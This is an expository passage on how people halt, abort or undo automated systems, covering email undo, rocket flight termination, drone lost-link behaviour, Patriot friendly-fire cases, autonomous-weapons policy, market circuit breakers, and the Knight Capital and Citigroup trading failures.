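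The program must save the key before sending the request, or a crash could erase it. It must use the same key for every retry and a new one for every new purchase. The airline must save the key and the booking in one atomic transaction. If it saved the booking first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would still buy a second seat.

Cancellations need keys too, since a repeated refund is also an error. A cancellation can also arrive before the booking it is meant to cancel, if the network delays the booking request. The airline then has to record the cancellation and reject the booking request when it arrives.

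### Undo for system operators

A write-ahead log protects data against crashes, but not against mistakes that the system carries out correctly. If an operator misconfigures a spam filter and it deletes good mail, the log records those deletions as valid, committed changes. Restoring a backup would lose any mail that arrived after the backup was made.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email system that could recover from operators' mistakes without losing the mail that arrived afterward. Studies they cite attribute roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error. In their method, the operator rewinds the whole system to a point before the mistake, repairs the fault, and then replays every request made since then by users and outside senders.

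To make the replay possible, a separate program in front of the mail server recorded each request before the server handled it. The program recorded what the person wanted, such as delivering or deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did in response. The repaired server could then handle the replayed requests correctly, whereas replaying the original server's changes would have repeated the mistake.

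Replay can change things that users have already seen. A better spam filter, for example, might remove a message that someone has read. Many systems that roll back and replay don't go back past the point where information has reached the outside world. Brown and Patterson's system could, and it compared what users had seen with what the replay produced. It ignored differences that nobody could have noticed, since most of these were intended effects of the repair. If a message that a user had seen was missing or different, the system put a note in the mailbox to apologize and explain.

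Users may also have acted on what they saw. Someone might have deleted a message because its text was garbled, and the repair might then restore the text. The system had no way to determine whether the user would still want to delete the message, so it was designed to cancel the deletion and notify the user. This policy can bring back unwanted messages but avoids destroying useful ones.

Rejected mail needed different treatment, because the sender might respond to a rejection by phoning or by writing to another address. Once the system had sent a final rejection, it would not deliver the message on replay. It therefore waited, typically for four hours, before sending one. In the meantime, it notified the sender that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying. If the operator fixed the fault within that time, the message could still arrive normally.

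Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic for 10,000 users. It added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of recorded requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, and replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as the original peak traffic. Undoing a mistake made half an hour earlier at peak load would therefore take about 33 minutes, plus the repair itself. During recovery, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new messages had to wait. A full day of such traffic would take more than 18 hours to replay, so a mistake is much faster to undo if it is noticed early.

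The rewind was slow mainly because the system copied files in a way that let the operator reverse the rewind. The storage equipment's built-in restore function took about eight seconds but permanently erased the later snapshots. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether real operators recovered better with the system. They also did not try to recall mail that users had already sent.

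## Aborting missiles, drones and automated air defences, from the 1950s

A missile's operator can sometimes destroy it in flight but cannot recall it. US test ranges came to depend on destruct commands in the 1950s, when a missile that veered off course could reach a town within minutes. In December 1956, however, a Snark cruise missile launched from Cape Canaveral, Florida, did not respond to its destruct command and disappeared in the direction of Brazil.

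### Destroying a rocket in flight

Stopping the engines of a rocket full of fuel doesn't make it safe, because it then falls. A flight termination system therefore breaks the rocket up while it is still far from people. O'Callaghan wrote in the magazine *Aerospace America* in 2023 that explosive charges typically open a hole between the fuel and the oxidizer. The propellant should then explode in the air, leaving scattered debris instead of a largely intact rocket that could hit a populated area.

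In the classic design, the explosive charges that destroy the rocket have their own radio receiver and battery. A failed guidance system is one of the most likely reasons for destroying a rocket, so the destruct command must not pass through that system. Ranges usually fit two receivers in case one fails, and they encode the command so that a stray radio signal can't set off the charges.

The rule for destroying a rocket in flight is simple enough to apply in seconds. Before the launch, safety staff draw lines on a map around the places they must protect. During the flight, a computer keeps calculating where the rocket would land if its engines quit at that moment. If this point reaches a line, the safety officer destroys the rocket without first finding out what is wrong with it. In 1998, a short circuit disabled a Titan IV's guidance about 40 seconds after launch, and the range destroyed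 the rocket at 45 seconds.

The lines must be far enough out to allow for delay. Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a person might take three to five seconds to decide. If the predicted landing point is moving toward a town at 2 km per second, it covers 6 to 10 km in that time. If a computer decides in five milliseconds, the point moves only 10 meters.

Destroying a rocket also endangers people underneath. In 2011 an unarmed Minuteman missile launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California headed east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Officials blew it up and nobody was hurt, but Burton Catledge, then a commander at the base, recalls that they could not confirm whether anyone was in the area where the debris fell.

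Chinese officials faced a similar choice in 1996, when a Long March 3B drifted off course immediately after launch. According to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, they decided not to destroy the rocket because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. It crashed close to a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest that hundreds died.

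In 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 flew from Cape Canaveral with an onboard system that could decide whether to destroy the rocket. Such a system is faster than a person and keeps working when the rocket is over the horizon and out of range of the ground antennas. It also saves the launch site up to 72 hours of reconfiguring its equipment for each new rocket. Wayne Monteith, who oversaw the launch for the Air Force, had confidence in the data but still found the launch "very tense".

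### Starship's 40 seconds

SpaceX's Starship rocket carried an onboard system of this kind on its first full test flight on April 20, 2023. Some of its engines failed and it began to tumble. The FAA (2023) wrote to SpaceX that the safety system issued a destruct command and that Starship broke up after an "unexpected delay". SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected.

The letter does not give the length of the delay. The usual figure of 40 seconds comes from SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, in an online audio chat described by Gizmodo. Fortune (2023) put the delay at "nearly a minute". Either way, the few seconds the computer saved over a human officer made little difference. Noticing, deciding and delivering the command all went well, and almost all the stop latency came from the last two steps.

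Musk said that the charges took "way too long to rupture the tanks" and that the thicker air lower down had probably helped destroy the rocket. O'Callaghan found no clear statement from Musk or SpaceX on whether the charges had contributed. If they had not, Starship would have broken up at about the same moment without any command. A test that checked only whether the detonators fired would not have revealed the problem.

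The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico. Donald Edberg, a professor of launch vehicle design, said he had never seen such a long delay, and that a rocket heading in another direction could have killed people on the ground.

The FAA closed the investigation that September and accepted a list of 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. Before flying again, SpaceX had to show that it had carried out the actions that affected public safety. It fitted larger explosive charges, according to OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023). On the second flight, in November, controllers lost contact with the upper stage, and the company said the automatic system had triggered. OPB judged that the upgrade seemed to have worked.

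### What a drone does when its link fails

A drone pilot may be hundreds of miles away, and every command, including the command to abort, depends on a radio link. The drone's computer must be able to detect when that link fails. Commonly, the control station sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If several in a row don't arrive, the computer treats the link as lost and starts a preset behavior. Similarly, a factory robot's emergency-stop circuit stops the robot if its wire is cut.

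The designer has to choose how many missed heartbeats to allow. Suppose the station sends one every second and the drone flies at 30 meters per second. The drone travels 150 meters before it reacts if the limit is five, and 1.8 km if the limit is 60. But a drone with the lower limit may abandon its mission whenever it passes behind a hill.

Choosing the behavior is harder, because the designer does not know where the drone will be or why the link will fail:

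| Preset behavior | Where it works | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Open country with a clear route home | The route crosses other air traffic, or an enemy follows the drone to its operators |
| Circle and wait | A brief interruption | The link never comes back and the fuel runs out |
| Land immediately | An empty field | A busy road, or ground that the enemy holds |
| Self-destruct | A rocket heading for a town | The vehicle is healthy and only the ground radio has failed |
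| Continue the mission | A survey along a cleared route | The operator was about to cancel |

Designers often combine these responses to a lost signal, so that a drone circles for a few minutes, then flies home, and lands early if its battery runs low. But no sequence suits every case, because the loss alone doesn't indicate the cause.

O'Callaghan describes two rocket launches that show how misleading a lost signal can be. In May 2017 controllers lost contact with Rocket Lab's first Electron four minutes into its flight, and a safety officer destroyed it at an altitude of 224 km, although it was on course. The company later traced the lost signal to a programming error in ground equipment. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 flew in the wrong direction from French Guiana, passed over the town of Kourou and stopped sending data about nine minutes after launch. It still put its two satellites into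 orbit, but at 20.6 degrees to the equator instead of 3.

An aircraft's preset response to a lost link can also fail to start. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from southern Maryland. It should have returned to its airfield, but it flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, about 40 miles from the city. The Navy blamed a software fault. The operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and brought the helicopter back. Without that second station, they would have had no way to correct the fault, because the failed software was meant to control the helicopter when they could not.

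### Jamming and the power to abort

An enemy may jam a drone's control signal with noise, so that the operator can neither steer the drone nor call off its attack. If the drone goes home whenever it loses its link, anyone with a jammer can abort its mission. Military designers therefore have a strong reason to make the drone continue its attack instead, although this leaves the operator with the least control.

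Russian and Ukrainian forces have used two ways around jamming. One is to control the drone through a thin optical fiber that unwinds behind it. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fiber, so the operator can still turn the drone away at the last moment, unless the fiber snags or breaks. The other is to let the operator pick a target on the screen and have the drone's own computer follow it from there, so the drone can finish the attack even if the link is lost.

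With this second method, the point of no return comes earlier. Suppose a drone locks onto a truck 500 meters away and flies toward it at 25 meters per second, reaching it in 20 seconds. If a school bus pulls up beside the truck, an operator with a working link can still abort for most of that time. If jamming starts just after the lock, the operator can no longer abort and may not see the bus. A designer can build in a time limit or a boundary on the map, but neither would detect the bus.

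Jamming can also cut a crew off from its commanders. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defense, reports the Iranian account that the operator tried to get authorization but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and fired two missiles. A rule requiring the crew to hold fire if it got no answer would have saved the airliner, but the crew might have been killed if the target had been a real cruise missile, which they had been told to expect.

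### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, although both units had human operators.

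Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot covers lower and far more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for step-by-step human control, and after Patriot's use against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic operation.

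The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22, 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the UK inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

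The battery's crew did check the aircraft's identity. Military aircraft carry a system that automatically answers a coded radio signal, but when the crew's equipment sent one, no answer came. The Tornado's system had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring unit and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

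According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew then launched the missile themselves. This was a worse failure of human oversight than an unused veto, because the crew approved the mistake. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the types Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

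FlightGlobal adds that the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their unit had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

After this, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This precaution failed on April 2, when, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode,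 the first available launcher fired. The missile used its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The official summary that Central Command released in 2004 differs on the launch order. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command center ordered the launch of two missiles after two batteries had each reported a hostile missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". On this account, both batteries had made the same mistake about the same aircraft, so the second report was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be and added little protection against error.

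An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the crew ever knew they were shooting at an F/A-18. Nothing they believed at the time gave them a reason to abort. Central Command said it would not discipline anyone.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed the two fatal shootdowns of friendly aircraft on poor identification equipment, weak links between air defense systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. The war instead involved nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The units shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but those two mistakes made up almost a fifth of their 11 engagements. Operators could therefore be badly wrong to trust the computer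 when it reported a missile, even though it was nearly always right about aircraft.

The Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements with enemy missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of those missiles caused any damage or deaths, but the Board still recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

The Air Force immediately took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that getting permission is often too slow against a ballistic missile, and that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially during unscripted events.

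Friendly fire is also still a problem on ships. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the cruiser fired at US aircraft over the Red Sea in December 2024. One missile destroyed an F/A-18 and another narrowly missed a second, but nobody died.

### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing, and a weapon with a jammed link can only end the engagement.

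The directive also calls for clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. It does not set a minimum time for a person to react or require a person to approve each shot.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, such as missiles. The policy therefore relies most on supervision for the weapons whose operators have the least time to use a veto.

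Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Its basic terms are also still disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the definitions and writes that the military is adding AI to its weapons without agreement on which of them count as autonomous.

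### Is a veto of a few seconds human control?

Many of the guns and short-range missiles that defend ships and bases can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that this is too little time for an operator to deliberate meaningfully and, if necessary, abort. Militaries automated these weapons because people were too slow, so it makes little sense to rely on people to catch the computer's mistakes. The study also objects to blaming accidents on "human error", because this can hold junior operators responsible for how others designed the system.

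Hawley's objection is about attention as much as speed. A general described the Patriot operator's job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen where almost nothing happens, and they lose the habit of making the decisions themselves. Drivers supervising automated cars have a similar problem. Hawley considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice.

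The argument for a short veto is that a ship's crew facing a dozen missiles may be dead before it finishes considering each one. Hawley himself supports near-autonomous operation against such attacks and warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much. People also exercise control earlier, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic mode and set limits on when the weapon may fire. A commander who allows automatic fire only against fast objects approaching from the open sea has made a real decision about the use of force, even if nobody can review each shot.

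More time does not guarantee a better decision either. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark observed an Iraqi aircraft for an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. The aircraft then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy responded by giving its captains in the Persian Gulf more freedom to fire, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard.

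These cases weaken the idea that a veto gives real control as long as the operator has a certain number of seconds to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, ten times as long as the operator of a weapon that allows six seconds, but nearly everything they knew came from the computer they were supposed to check. A veto gives control over a particular shot only if the operator has time to think and another source of information. A newer version of the French Crotale system, for example, has an infrared camera, which can show whether a mark on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. An operator with six seconds and no such source can do little except accept the computer's assessment, so the meaningful human decision is the earlier one to switch on automatic fire.

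Some of the remedies from 2003 therefore do not rely on intervention in the final minute. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's identification system after takeoff and changing the Tornado so that any failure of the system triggered a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for aircraft returning to base.

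## Halting automated trading since 1987

An exchange can stop trading almost instantly, because no trade exists until its computers match a buyer with a seller. But a halt doesn't remove anyone's reason for selling. An investor who needs cash that afternoon can't sell to raise it, and a bank that has completed one of two linked trades has to wait to complete the other.

### Circuit breakers for a whole market

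On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by almost 23%. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors used formulas to sell more as prices fell. The volume overwhelmed the exchanges, and reports of prices and trades arrived late. The next day, trading stopped in one stock after another, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. Rumors spread that some clearinghouses, which guarantee that traders get paid, had failed.

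A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady recommended planned halts in place of "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted such halts in October 1988, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. The halts covered stocks, options and stock index futures together, so sellers could not move to a market that was still open.

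The planners expected regular reviews to keep these thresholds at falls of about 12% and 20%. But the thresholds stayed fixed as the Dow rose, and by July 1996 they represented falls of only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges then raised them to 350 and 550 points. The breaker first tripped at 2:36 p.m. on October 27, 1997, when the Dow was down just 4.54%.

All the firms that the SEC's staff interviewed said the first halt came too early. Trading had been orderly, and most firms had their traders wait out the 30 minutes. Prices fell quickly after trading resumed, and at 3:30 p.m. they reached the second threshold, which closed the market half an hour early. The next day the Dow rose 4.7%. The SEC's staff concluded that the early closing did not appear necessary.

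The thresholds are now percentages of the previous day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), from the exchanges and their industry advisers, sets out the current rules. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

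### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. In a joint study published that September, the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, traced the crash to a mutual fund company that had started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price.

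This rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before the exchange intervened, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange's Stop Logic function triggers such a pause when the orders waiting to execute would move the price too far. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, pointed out that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

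CME Group credits the five-second pause with the recovery in share prices that day. It has an interest in saying so, but regulators also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. Few people could have assessed the situation and decided to buy in five seconds, so the pause probably worked by giving buyers' programs time to enter new orders before the next wave of sales.

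Individual stocks had no such pause, and many reached their lowest prices after the futures had begun to recover. Trading firms had built their own stops, which paused their programs after a large price move so that staff could check for errors. These stops were sensible protection for each firm, but many tripped at about the same time, which removed buyers from the market. Some orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as a penny that dealers did not expect anyone to accept. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip, because its lowest threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell by about 9%.

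In June 2010 the SEC approved a halt for individual stocks. A 10% price move within five minutes would stop trading in a stock for five minutes on every US exchange, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). SIFMA, a trade association for banks and brokers, writes in *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* that the SEC banned stub quotes that November and that exchanges later introduced price bands. The bands block any trade too far from a stock's recent price, so they stop the bad trade itself, whereas the 10% halt takes effect only after the price has moved.

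### Canceling trades by rule

These changes came too late to help investors who had sold shares for a penny on May 6. After the markets closed that day, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The SEC initially counted 286 affected securities, and the joint study later put the total at more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

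This rollback followed a rule and restored only part of the earlier state. Suppose a share last traded at $40 before 2:40. An investor who sold at $16, exactly 60% lower, got the shares back, but one who sold at $17 did not, despite losing $23 a share.

A cancellation could also hurt a buyer who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $10 and resold them two minutes later at $35, for a profit of $25,000. The exchange cancels the purchase, but the resale is only 12.5% below $40, so it stands. The trader has now sold 1,000 shares without owning any. If the price is back at $40, buying shares to cover the sale costs $40,000, and the profit becomes a loss of $5,000.

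Traders who foresee that their purchases may be canceled have a reason not to buy during a crash, when the market most needs buyers. Many told regulators they objected to the 60% cutoff and to the opaque way the exchanges had applied it. In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules for canceling trades. If traders know the cutoff in advance, they can at least work out which purchases are likely to stand.

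### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Investors who expect trading to stop have a reason to sell first. If enough of them do, the circuit breaker causes part of the fall it is meant to interrupt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Fear of a trading halt may have added to the selling on the day of the 1987 crash. According to Financial History (2018), a newswire reported shortly after 1 p.m. that the SEC's chairman had spoken of a "very temporary" trading halt. The SEC quickly denied discussing a closure, but the Dow fell 112 points in the next hour. Prices were already collapsing, however, so the news may have made little difference.

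The SEC's staff examined data from October 27, 1997, to see whether the threshold for a trading halt pulls prices down toward it. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.03% per minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and by 0.10% per minute between the reopening and the second. Nearly all the firms the staff interviewed believed that the second threshold had pulled prices down. The staff were more cautious, because the fall hadn't accelerated steadily and had even slowed just before the threshold. They concluded that they couldn't settle the question from a single event.

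China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and abandoned it within a week. The breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index reached both thresholds on January 4 and again on January 7, when the market closed about half an hour after opening. CFA Institute (2016), an association of investment professionals, called this the shortest trading day in the Chinese stock market's 25-year history. Regulators suspended the breaker that day.

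Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

Theory also supports the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, trading surges as the market nears the threshold, and prices swing much more, which makes a halt more likely. Their analysis of market data supported these predictions. The breaker also generally lowers the overall price level in the model, according to MIT Sloan. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, however, the overall effect on investors can be good or bad.

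The main evidence against the magnet effect comes from March 2020, when fears about Covid-19 caused four US halts in eight trading days. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell. Prices on average steadied after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also reports a stabilizing effect overall, with more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest, although prices were more volatile just after trading reopened. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

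The exchanges had an interest in two of these three verdicts. The calm was also limited, since on three of the four days the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second. Traders had almost no time on those mornings to react to an approaching threshold, so these halts are a weak test of the magnet effect.

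The spacing of the thresholds may explain some of the disagreement. In China the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. In 1997 the gap was about 2.6 points, and the second halt also closed the market for the day. In both cases, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear that they wouldn't be able to sell until the next day. In March 2020 the next threshold was six points away and would have stopped trading for only another 15 minutes, so investors had less reason to rush to sell. But the markets also differed in other ways. For example, individual investors did a large share of the trading in China.

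### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide breaker responds to a general fall in prices, so it may not trip when a single firm's program goes wrong. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On August 1, 2012, it received 212 small customer orders, and its software turned them into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the failure happened.

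The fault was in Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

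In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new function on an updated server and Power Peg on a server that still had the old code. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

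When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the requests were filled, but it did not pass this to the router.

Knight had received warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

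At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customer orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router.

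Staff searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Such a rollback is often sensible when trouble starts just after an update. But incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which activated Power Peg in the old code, so the rollback spread the fault to these seven servers.

Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have stopped new orders before anyone had found the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its response, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". A factory worker can press an emergency stop without first diagnosing the robot, but Knight's staff had no equivalent rule, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute on average for 45 minutes. A mistaken disconnection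 would have interrupted a router that handled about 1% of US share trading, but done much less harm.

When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies, none of which it had meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and had to buy those shares back. The $460 million loss came from these positions. Other investors had also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

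### Order limits, kill functions and lost connections

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had been subject to most of it since July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, that are clearly the wrong size or price, or that appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's was the first case the SEC brought under the rule, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

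The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, another order for that customer must be a mistake. Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have done little, and the firm needed a limit on their combined size.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect, mainly by listing those it already had and confirming that they worked. The review did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders.

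The European Union's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, require firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. At Knight, canceling open orders would not have been enough, because the router would have sent more. The firm also had to stop the router or cut its connection.

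A firm's own kill function might fail along with the rest of its software. A companion EU standard therefore requires exchanges to be able to cancel a firm's orders, for example if the firm asks them to because it can't do so itself. The exchange's control is closer to a true kill switch because it does not depend on the firm's faulty software.

Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, for cases in which the firm cannot send a command. The firm's computer and the exchange send each other regular signals, called heartbeats. If the heartbeats stop, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders so that other traders cannot accept outdated prices that the firm is unable to withdraw. However, a brief network fault can also cancel orders the firm still wants, including those meant to limit a loss.

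Neither kill functionality nor cancel-on-disconnect removes the positions a firm has already acquired. Suppose a faulty program has bought 1 million shares at $20 and has open orders for another 400,000. Canceling the open orders still leaves the firm with $20 million of unwanted shares. Selling them is a compensation, like a refund in a saga. If the firm gets an average of $19.50 a share, it loses $500,000. If the program was buying the shares to offset the risk of another trade, stopping it halfway also leaves a partial action, with only some of that risk offset.

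### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the dollar value. At about $7,684 per unit, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The FCA, one of the two UK regulators that fined Citigroup, gives a minute-by-minute account in its *Final Notice* (2024).

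The trader checked one field that should have shown the basket's value. But the program had no price data and had used a price of minus one, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's banking regulator, 65 of them reported hard blocks, which are automatic limits that a trader cannot override. The trader could dismiss all the others with a single click, and did so without scrolling down. One of these dismissible warnings was for baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing data it did not show the basket's value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that did show the remaining total, about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. (People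 who approve the actions of software agents can fall into the same habit.)

By the FCA's figures, the basket ended up as follows:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped the order before trading | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data or a closed market stopped it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| It remained active until the trader canceled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |
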